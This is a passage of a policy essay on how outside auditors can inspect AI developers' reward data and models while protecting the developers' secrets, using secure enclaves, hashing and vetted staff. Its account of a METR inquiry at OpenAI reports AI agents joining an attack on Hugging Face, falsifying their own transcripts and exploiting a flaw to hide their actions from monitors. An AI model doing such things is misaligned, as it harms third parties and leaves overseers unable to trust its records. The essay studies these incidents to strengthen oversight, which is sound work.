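In two later disputes, judges found OpenAI's proposed limits on access too narrow. In the authors' case, OpenAI offered to disclose up to 20,000 words of a dataset called English Colang, arguing that handing over all of it would place it on a less secure system. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to produce the whole dataset but let the company keep details such as the dataset's size secret, and told the two sides to file a new security protocol. In the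 other dispute, OpenAI wanted to search 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations itself and hand over only the results. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026), a magistrate judge rejected this, and a district judge upheld her order.

Neither ruling binds a company that has invited an auditor in, and plaintiffs have rights that auditors lack. But the objection to company-run searches applies to audits too. The company would learn what the auditor suspects, and the auditor would have to trust that the company had searched everywhere.

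### Britain's Huawei centre

The longest-running precedent is a centre that the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei set it up under an agreement with the British government so that specialists could examine its equipment for security flaws before and after British networks installed it. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. Its staff held the security clearance that members of the intelligence services need, and the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked each year that they could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. A board that included government officials, telecoms companies and a senior Huawei executive oversaw the arrangement.

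The centre had time and its own tools, which most visitors to a reading room lack. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records 39 staff at the end of 2019 and 42 product evaluations that year. The staff kept improving their own scanning software, and the board said they could not have analysed such large products effectively without it. They reported flaws to the government, the affected networks and Huawei at the same time, and found more in 2019 than in 2018. Some were serious enough that the government's cyber security centre required Huawei to rewrite the code.

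Even so, for years the staff could not be sure that the source code they read matched the code in the equipment. Equipment runs a binary, which is built from source code. To prove a match, inspectors build their own binary from the source code and check that it is equivalent to the installed one. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the government's aim that the centre should be able to do this "routinely". Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* notes that, without such a check, a supplier could submit a clean version for review and install another with a hidden way in.

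By the end of 2019, nine years after it opened, the centre had confirmed a match for eight product builds. The board complained that each match remained "a bespoke project" because Huawei's normal manufacturing process did not produce one automatically. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British network operators, and the centre had to analyse each separately. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on matching the following year but no overall improvement in Huawei's software quality. The government's specialists attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference.

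Reward data presents the same difficulty, since an auditor may read a grader prompt without knowing whether it scored the training episodes. Secure enclaves, discussed in the next section, may help with this. A developer may also edit a grader several times during a run. An auditor who sees only the latest version of the health prompt would miss line 8 if someone had deleted it a week before training ended, after it had already shaped the model.

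Because the centre depended on Huawei, the trade restrictions that the United States placed on the company in 2019 also covered the centre and delayed some of its purchases of testing tools. They did not disrupt that year's evaluations, but the board wanted a more sustainable solution.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI

The closest precedent inside an AI company dates from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when about 1,200 of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) began exchanging messages they should not have been able to send. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*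 (2026) describes what the researchers saw and how they were given access to it.

The researchers and OpenAI planned a two-day visit, but it became three visits totalling six days because the first sets of data were incomplete.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Little with confidence, since they did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts |
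| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | That the set held only a minority of the attack's activity |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 more, some of them repeats | That they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |

OpenAI had assembled the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether the set was complete, the researchers took 100 random messages from the agents and tried to trace each to its sender. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the sender of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a fuller set, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

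Seeing the missing material changed the findings. On their first two visits, the researchers thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, referred to a stage of the agents' project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, and that one of its successors had organised much of the work. They discovered only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another.

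METR praises OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and does not accuse the company of hiding anything. OpenAI was still investigating the attack, and after the first visit it had turned down a request for broader data because gathering the data would take too long. So a selection of data can mislead an auditor even if nobody intends it to. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, the researchers would have had to publish with only a warning that the data might be incomplete.

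Six days was still a short time to study more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The researchers had an AI model search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour. On the last visit, they did not have time to study much of the analysis from three of these searches. OpenAI helped by letting them run the model at 400 million tokens a minute instead of 40 million.

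The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and described some deceptive behaviour in misleadingly mild terms. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. An auditor with tools from another source, such as an open model installed on the company's machine, could at least compare the results.

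The inquiry did not cover reward data, and its agreed questions left out how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. METR, however, has separately called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The test for missing data would also work on reward data. An auditor could pick a hundred scored training episodes at random from the company's records, ask which grader produced each score, and rerun the graders on a few of those episodes. If no grader on the company's list accounts for a score, the list is incomplete. The auditor should do this on the first day to leave time to ask for the rest.

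## Letting auditors test the data without seeing it: remote code and secure enclaves

An auditor can also test reward data without reading it. The auditor writes a program that runs on the data and receives only the result. This works well for preference datasets and reward models, which are too large to read in full anyway, but poorly for grader prompts, because any useful result about a ten-line prompt reveals part of it. Published trials so far have used training text and finished models rather than reward data, but the same methods would work on reward data.

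### Remote execution

In remote execution, the data stay on the developer's machines and the auditor's code travels to them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, demonstrated this with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. EleutherAI played the developer and hosted a private training dataset. The two groups used PySyft, OpenMined's open-source library, and followed these steps:

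1. The auditor received mock data, which were invented records with the same fields and structure as the real ones.
2. The auditor wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. The auditor submitted the program to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes.
4. PySyft ran the approved program on the real data.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary that contained none of the documents.

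The dataset held over 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text. It also included private material from the UK AI Security Institute with many passages about three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. The program scored each document by how often an agent's name appeared in it, giving more weight to names that were rare across the collection.

| Search term | Share of documents returned | Precision | Recall |
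|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Precision is the share of returned documents that concern the agent, and recall is the share of all documents about the agent that the search found. The search for "RSV" returned about 60 documents, of which about seven were relevant, and it missed four in ten of the relevant documents in the dataset. EleutherAI puts the total number of flagged documents at roughly 60, which fits the percentages only if the searches returned many of the same documents. The results were good enough to answer the auditor's question of whether the dataset contained any material on these agents.

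For the health chatbot, an auditor could write a program that finds every preference entry in which only one of the two answers mentions a doctor, then counts how often the answer without the mention won. Suppose 12,000 of the 100,000 entries qualify, and the answer that didn't mention a doctor won in 7,800 of them, or 65%. That would be good reason to suspect that the data discourage referrals, and a competitor could do almost nothing with those two counts. The answers without a doctor might have won because their tone was warmer, so the auditor would still need a second test that varies only whether the answer mentions a doctor.

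Remote execution shows the developer what the auditor suspects, as would the searches that OpenAI offered to run itself in the copyright suits. The auditor also has to trust that the code ran unchanged and on the right data. A company with something to hide could run the program on a cleaned copy of the dataset and return a plausible answer. EleutherAI acknowledges this gap and lists fixing it as future work.

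### What a result can give away

The developer has to check results as well as code. A dishonest auditor's program could return the first hundred entries under the heading "examples", or hide text in the decimal places of an average. Questions that are harmless separately can also reveal data when their answers are combined. If an auditor asks for a count over the whole dataset and then for the same count without one entry, the difference reveals something about that entry.

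Statisticians have standard defences against this. The Government Digital Service (2025), a British government body, describes a pilot for sharing data between countries that hides any result below 5 and adds random noise to the rest. The noise follows a rule called differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a published figure. At the pilot's setting, the noise in a simple count would stay below 3 about 95% of the time, so it would hardly affect a count of 7,800.

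These defences protect individual records, which matters if a preference dataset contains users' conversations. They do little to protect a developer's commercial secrets, because those are often patterns across the whole dataset. If an auditor asks what share of the entries concern coding, adding a little noise will not hide the answer. Someone at the company has to consider what a competitor could learn from each result, and the agreement should let the company refuse to release a result only if it gives a reason.

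### How an enclave proves which program ran

Whoever operates a computer can normally read everything on it, and can claim to run one program while running another. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that stops the operator from reading what is inside it and exposes any false claim about which program it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

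An enclave depends on two tools from cryptography, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice find two files that share one. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

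The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives its private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip. An audit in an enclave then goes as follows:

1. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything that the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
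2. As the software loads, from the firmware up to the audit program, each layer hashes the next.
3. The auditor sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the hashes and this number. The number shows that the report is not an old one.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the software both sides agreed on.
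5. If everything matches, the auditor sends the test material through an encrypted channel tied to that report.

A hash is useful in step 4 only if the auditor knows which software produced it. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer built from public source code that anyone can rebuild into an identical file with the same hash. Inspectors at Britain's Huawei centre spent years trying to establish a similar match between the code they read and the code in the equipment.

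Users of an enclave still have to trust the chip maker, because the lowest layers of software are secret. Trask and colleagues say that the chip maker and the company running the computers would have to collude to defeat the protection, but recent attacks suggest this claim is too strong.

The same mechanism can keep two parties' data secret from each other. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check the attestation, send in their figures, and learn only who has more. In an audit of reward data, the developer would load a reward model and the auditor would load test answers. The program would release average scores, and neither side would see what the other had loaded.

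Real audits are harder because the programs may also be secret. A developer may not want to show the code that runs its model, and an auditor may not want to show how a test works. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

### The pilots with Anthropic and Google

OpenMined first tried this with an AI company in 2024. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested a language model on biology questions inside an enclave that included an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing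 and approving the code.

The pilot used only five rows of data and GPT-2, an old public model that stood in for Anthropic's own. Both sides could also see how the model was built, which a company would not normally allow. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot missed its main goal because neither side had real secrets to protect.

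Google came closer two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported in August that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, without seeing its weights, and that Google could not see their test questions. The evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. No model had ever processed AVERI's questions, which covered subjects such as weapons and self-harm.

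Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the Google pilot. Google's software used proprietary components that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect or restrict all of the code. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust the company it was testing, which made the model, ran the computers and vouched for the enclave. This was probably tolerable when the aim was to keep test questions out of Google's training data. It would be less tolerable if an auditor suspected that the company might substitute a different reward model.

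Size should not prevent a similar audit of many reward models. The health chatbot's reward model takes up 14 gigabytes, and the processor in the Google pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory. A grader prompt that runs on one of the largest language models is harder to test. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verification by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that current enclaves are generally impractical for models whose weights fill several thousand gigabytes. Newer hardware should help. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between several processors.

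### Results that outsiders can check

An attestation can also let people who took no part in an audit check its result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, describes a procedure for this. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and test data. The auditor and the developer then load their encrypted files into an enclave, which runs the tests and produces a single result. The attestation, which the enclave publishes in a public log, ties that result to hashes of the model, code and data.

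If an auditor published a finding about the health chatbot's reward model in this way, readers could see that it came from a particular file and test without learning anything about the contents of either. The company could not later claim that the auditor had tested a different version.

The Cambridge group built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models). The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks.

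| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio matches the run without an enclave. The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run and was about 100 times slower. If an auditor had a grader score 10,000 health answers and write 100 tokens of explanation for each, the million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and under an hour and a half on the GPU, though the enclave run would cost only $58.

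Most of this overhead came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead factor of about five with GPUs that support enclaves. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia engineers' figure of less than 5% for the H100. Even the higher overhead would be manageable for an audit of a few thousand answers.

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves in 2025, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In TEE.fail, the attacker puts a device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. Intel (2025) explains that the attacker can then build a dictionary matching encrypted values to the original ones, which works for data with few possible values. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000.

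The researchers used TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations on fully updated machines. An attacker with one of these signing keys can sign a false report. The researchers showed they could run an AI program without protection and still pass Nvidia's check. According to SecurityWeek, the two earlier attacks worked only on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail affects the latest products.

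The chip makers do not plan to fix this. Intel considers physical attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no countermeasures for the same reason. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack that used software alone, without physical access, to extract the secret from which AMD's first processors of this type derive their signing keys.

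The risk in an audit depends on who holds the machine. If the developer keeps it in its own data centre, the auditor can't read the reward data, but the developer could read the auditor's tests or forge the attestation. If the auditor holds it, the auditor could read the developer's files. Developers will usually insist on holding it because a reward model is worth more than a set of test answers. An auditor who agrees to this should treat the attestation only as evidence against mistakes and casual dishonesty, since a determined company could defeat it.

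A commercial data centre that neither side controls would be better. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers would also make forgery harder. However, breaking any one of those enclaves would then be enough to leak the data.

### Hashing reward data at the start of a run

An enclave can prove that a test used a particular file, but not that the file is the one the company used in training months earlier. The company can provide part of the missing evidence cheaply if it prepares for it in advance:

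1. Before training starts, it hashes every grader prompt, rubric collection, preference dataset, reward model and piece of scoring code.
2. It sends the list of hashes to the auditor, or posts it in a public log that records the date.
3. Whenever staff change a file during the run, the company hashes the new version and adds it to the list.
4. When the audit takes place, the auditor hashes the files in the reading room or the enclave and compares the results with the list.

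If someone had added line 8 to the health prompt and deleted it a week before the end, the list would contain three hashes for that file, and the auditor could ask for all three versions. If the company showed only the last, it would have to explain the other two hashes. It could not invent a harmless middle version that matched the recorded hash. A competitor could learn nothing useful from the list except the number of files and the dates of changes.

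A competitor can sometimes work out the contents of a short file from its hash. Suppose the competitor has guessed the wording of the ten-line prompt but not its numbers. With 11 possible starting scores and 10 possible values for each of the five rules that add or subtract points, there are 1.1 million combinations. The competitor can hash all of them on a laptop in seconds and find the one that matches the list. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and showing the string only to the auditor.

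Hashing the chatbot's 160 megabytes of preference entries takes about a second. If the company does not want to load the whole dataset for the audit, it can hash each entry, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one hash remains. For 100,000 entries, this takes 17 rounds. The company can later prove that any entry the auditor picks belongs to the original dataset by showing that entry and 17 hashes.

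A matching hash does not show that the file was any good, or even that the company used it. The company could hash a clean health prompt, train with a different one, and show auditors the clean one. It could also leave a grader off the list. The method doesn't help with training runs that finished before the company began hashing its files, so a company that expects to be audited should start now, at almost no cost.

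### Proving what happened in training

To connect the hashed files to the training run, the auditor needs records of the run. If the company also hashes its scored episodes during training, it cannot alter them unnoticed before the auditor reruns the graders on a random sample. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar sequence for checking AI computing in general. Devices on the network would record what passes between machines, a commitment such as a hash would fix the records, and inspectors would later test random samples in an isolated environment. Because the devices make the records, inspectors would depend less on what the company chose to record.

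Scoring code gives the same result every time, but a language model may give the same answer 7 points on one run and 6 on the next. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, even adding the same numbers in a different order on a GPU can change the result slightly. An auditor who reruns a grader prompt should therefore score each answer several times and check whether the recorded score is likely. A prototype presented at the workshop overcomes some of these problems for a model's outputs.

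Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware or show anyone the files. Such a proof is mathematical evidence that a calculation was done correctly, and anyone can check it without learning the calculation's secret inputs. A developer could prove that the reward model with a given hash gave a certain answer a score of 2.1 without revealing the model.

*Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a note by a researcher who works on these proofs, estimates that they still take more than 1,000 times as much computation as the plain calculation. It claims a tenfold improvement, tested on GPT-2. An auditor may need only a few hundred scores, so proofs could become practical for audits before they are practical for chatbots with millions of users. But like a hash, a proof about one file does not show that the company trained with that file.

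Research on proving facts about training itself is at an earlier stage. *PAL*M* (2026) uses Intel and Nvidia enclaves to attest to properties of large generative models, but assumes no physical attacks. The workshop summary lists evidence about training as a direction for future research. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

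For now, an auditor can catch a company that swaps a file after a training run, and can make it risky to hide a grader during it. Nobody can yet prove that a large model was trained on a particular set of reward data and nothing else.

### Querying a reward model

Even without an enclave, a company can let an auditor send answers to a reward model and read the scores. The simplest use is a paired test. The auditor scores 300 health answers, adds a sentence to each that recommends seeing a doctor, and scores them again. Suppose the average score falls from 1.9 to 1.2. By the formula given earlier, a drop of 0.7 means the reward model predicts people will prefer the version without that sentence about two-thirds of the time.

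A paired test finds only a bias that the auditor has already thought of. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI, called ARGO, that needs no such guess. It searches for a readable rubric that leads to the same choices as the reward model:

1. A language model writes many candidate rubrics.
2. Another language model, the judge, uses each rubric to choose between pairs of answers that the reward model has already scored.
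3. Each rubric gets a mark for how closely the judge's choices match those of the reward model.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the rubric-writing model towards rubrics with higher marks, and its next prompt includes notes on what worked.

The mark in step 3 is a penalty for the gap between the judge's probabilities and the reward model's, calculated with a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the reward model gives an 85% chance that people prefer answer B. The penalty is zero if the judge also gives 85%, 0.27 if it gives 50%, and 1.21 if it gives 15%. The aim is to find the rubric with the lowest average penalty.

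OpenAI applied ARGO to a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. The best rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of pairs that ARGO had not seen, where guessing would give 50%. Rubrics fitted directly to the users' own choices reached only about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out the inconsistencies of individual users. So an auditor who has the preference dataset still has a reason to ask for access to the reward model.

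The rubrics revealed some worrying preferences. The reward model gave higher scores to concrete answers, even when they had minor inaccuracies, and to answers that accepted the user's premise. It also appeared to penalise excessive caution. A reward model trained on the preferences of people who knew OpenAI's policies well gave more weight to accuracy and favoured short refusals. Another, trained on people's ratings of web pages, gave the higher score to the better-looking of two pages although its buttons did not work.

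Agreement of 76% leaves about a quarter of the choices unexplained, and a bias that affects only a few health questions could easily be missed there. ARGO also produces one rubric for a whole subject area, which Sodhi and colleagues admit can be too coarse. ARGO is a good way to find possible biases, which the auditor should then check with paired tests.

A company cannot let an auditor run queries of this kind without revealing its reward criteria, because the queries are designed to find them. ARGO turns part of a reward model into a page of text that an auditor could memorise, though nobody could memorise the model itself. Companies may not mind this very much, however, since OpenAI published extracts from the rubrics it found in its own reward models.

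Bulk queries would leak more. A competitor with scores for 100,000 pairs of answers could train a similar reward model on them, and the scores would be less noisy than human choices. Limiting the number of queries prevents most of this. The paired test needs only 600 scores. ARGO needs more, but Sodhi and colleagues say that clear patterns emerged from datasets much smaller than those used to train the reward models. A limit of several thousand queries would probably be enough for an auditor, and the company could raise it if the auditor explains why more are needed.

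### Grader prompts and the need for some raw data

These methods protect a grader prompt much less well than they protect preference data. A program can return an average over 100,000 preference entries without revealing any of them, but a ten-line prompt can't be averaged. If the auditor asks whether any line takes points away for sending the user elsewhere, a "yes" discloses line 8. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share, but a useful summary of this prompt would be about as long as the prompt.

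Running the grader inside an enclave hides the wording of its prompt, but an auditor can still infer its rules from the scores. The auditor would send answers with and without a referral and find that the referral lowers the score by two points. A few more pairs would reveal the points for correctness, simplicity and tone. The company can keep those other rules secret by limiting the tests to the behaviour in question, but it can't hide a rule from an auditor whose job is to find out whether the rule exists. It is usually simpler to let the auditor read the relevant grader prompts in a controlled room under a secrecy agreement.

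With large datasets, auditors still need to read some of the material. They can learn from mock data which fields a record has, but not how real people write. A program that looks for the word "doctor" would miss answers that tell the user to "see your GP" or "get that checked". EleutherAI ran into this problem when its searches missed many documents about products and laboratory supplies. It suggested that a developer could release small samples to help the auditor understand such misses. It also advised auditors to measure how well a program works before they run it on data they cannot see.

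An auditor of the health chatbot could combine the two approaches. The auditor would read 300 random entries in the reading room, mark by hand which answers recommend professional help, and improve the program until it agreed with those marks. The company would then run the program on all 100,000 entries. While reading, the auditor might also notice faults that no one had thought to write a program for, such as a batch in which the labelling company had recorded the preferences backwards.

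## Vetting auditors and binding them to secrecy

An outside auditor has to read a ten-line grader prompt to judge it, and cannot unlearn a secret that short. The company's protection therefore depends on whom it admits and what binds them. Some restrictions, such as background checks and a ban on holding shares in a rival, barely hinder an audit. Long waiting periods and an unlimited right to reject individuals hinder it a great deal, because few people have the necessary skills and a company could use the rules to keep out its critics.

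### Background checks and government clearance

A background check confirms who people are, where they have worked and whether they have a criminal record. A deeper one looks at debts and foreign ties. These checks can catch an impostor or someone a foreign government could pressure. Hurel and colleagues count exploitation by state-sponsored actors among the risks of outside access. But the checks can't show whether an honest person will describe the health grader to a friend at a rival company. Still, a check usually takes no more than a few weeks, and a company can fairly ask for one from anyone who will read a grader prompt.

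Government clearance takes longer and excludes more people. Applicants generally need an official body or a government contractor to sponsor them. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, and Britain normally expects several years of residence, but the people who can analyse a reinforcement learning run come from all over the world. Clearance also gives a government a say in who may audit a company it may want to favour or punish. The staff of Britain's Huawei centre needed clearance because they were looking for weaknesses in national phone networks. A rubric for refusing requests about biological weapons might also justify requiring clearance, but the headache rubric would not.

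However auditors are vetted, the agreement has to settle who can reject one. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. A company that can reject an auditor without giving a reason can do so because that auditor found a fault in an earlier audit. The agreement should list the acceptable grounds for rejection, such as an interest in a rival or an earlier breach of confidence, and let an arbitrator settle disputes within days.

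### Conflicts of interest

An auditor has a reason to overlook faults if they own shares in the audited company, and to leak if they own shares in a rival. Published rules mostly address leniency. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organisation to keeping anyone with a financial interest in a developer out of that developer's evaluation. It also rules out payment that depends on the result, and grants or investments from the companies Apollo evaluates. A developer worried about its reward data should ask for the same rule to cover interests in its competitors.

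Business ties are harder to avoid. Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models and is one of OpenAI's assessors, raises a similar question. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, repeats a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

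A strict rule against such ties would exclude many of the firms with the most practice at keeping clients' secrets, since large consulting and accounting firms sell services to almost everyone. The nonprofits have fewer ties but are small. CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so an evaluator can sometimes cover its own costs. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

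Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of ordinary business ties, and standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't help a developer whose secrets have gone to a competitor. Auditors should therefore be barred outright from holding financial interests in the developer's rivals.

### Working for rivals, now or later

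One measure under discussion, according to Reuters, would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The concern is reasonable, because someone who reads two competitors' graders within days of each other will struggle to keep what they learned separate, even with the best intentions.

If the ban covered whole organisations, outside auditors would be much less useful. Apollo Research argues that evaluators can build expertise in detecting deceptive models and spread the effort across several developers, which works only if several developers use them. METR has examined incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and has agreements with both, so it would have to choose between them. A ban on individuals would only require METR to send different people to each company, though it could not do that for many developers at once. Factories that make chips for competing designers,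 which Apollo Research cites as a precedent, have far more staff to divide among their clients.

An auditor that works for rival developers also has to control what its own staff can see. Apollo Research describes an internal interface that hides the developer's name, so an engineer running a test sees only "model 1". This suits tests of a finished model but would protect a grader prompt less, since anyone who read the prompt would still learn the method.

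Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles, because a former employee may go easy on old colleagues and a former auditor may take secrets to a new employer. A few months would probably protect most grader prompts, since developers replace their models so often, but knowledge of why an expensive dataset failed could stay valuable for longer.

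Long waits between audits would quickly use up the supply of auditors. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. If each had to wait a year before auditing another developer, each could audit for at most four months in every sixteen. Keeping six auditors constantly at work would take 24 people, about half as many as METR employs. A wait that applies only to jobs at rival developers would reduce the supply less, but it might discourage people who hope to work at one later from becoming auditors, unless somebody pays them during the wait.

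Such a wait may also be unenforceable against individuals in California, where several of the largest developers are based, because state law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a lawful job. A promise by the auditing organisation not to assign someone to a rival for six months is more likely to hold up, because California courts generally judge restrictions between businesses by whether they are reasonable.

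### Watching auditors and dividing the work

Company staff may also accompany auditors. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise in July and August 2026 for which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. Both researchers had company escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. Escorts evidently do not prevent critical findings about a technical system, since the researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

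Company escorts can hinder interviews, because an employee may not admit a mistake in front of a colleague who reports to the same manager. They also can't stop an auditor from remembering a prompt. If a company insists on escorts, they should come from its security staff, not the team under audit, and should leave while the auditors confer or interview people.

Dividing the material among auditors limits how much any one of them could leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain information only to part of the auditing team, on site and under a stricter secrecy agreement. For the health chatbot, one auditor might read the grader prompt while a colleague who hasn't seen it runs paired tests on the reward model. The first auditor could ask for a test of answers with and without a referral to a doctor, and the colleague could run it without learning the points in line 8.

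Auditors who each see only part of the material may miss patterns that run across it. If a batch of preference records penalises referrals for the same reason as line 8, an auditor who reads only the records may take the pattern for chance. METR's researchers misread the word "PHASEONE" until they saw most of the agents' messages together. At least one person should therefore see everything relevant to the question, and the company should vet that person most carefully.

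Dividing the work among organisations creates a similar gap. In November 2026 OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire separate subjects to assess, probably because their skills differ. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### What makes other professions keep secrets

Apollo Research argues that companies already know how to give outsiders access to valuable secrets, citing financial auditors and security firms. The penalties these outsiders face for breaching secrecy differ greatly in severity.

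| Who | What they see | Who can punish a leak | Possible punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors of listed American companies | Financial results before publication | Courts, the securities regulator, the accounting oversight board | Prison for insider trading, fines, a ban from auditing |
| Federal bank examiners | A bank's loans, weaknesses and official ratings | Courts, their agency | Up to a year in prison, loss of the job |
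| Security firms | Source code and unrepaired flaws | The client, through the courts, and prosecutors | Damages, lost business, prison for deliberate theft |
| AI auditors | Models, training records, sometimes reward data | The developer, through the courts, and prosecutors | Damages, lost access, prison for deliberate theft |

Financial auditors who leak client information risk losing their careers and going to prison. In 2014 a court sentenced Scott London, a former partner at the accounting firm KPMG, to 14 months in prison for passing a friend confidential information about several of the firm's clients. KPMG had to give up its audits of two of those clients, Herbalife and Skechers. Trading on a tip leaves records that investigators can trace.

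Bank examiners work for the government, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets they learn at work. Senior examiners must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they oversaw. Firms that receive leaked information can be penalized too. Goldman Sachs paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve after an employee who had been a bank examiner obtained confidential documents from a former colleague at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

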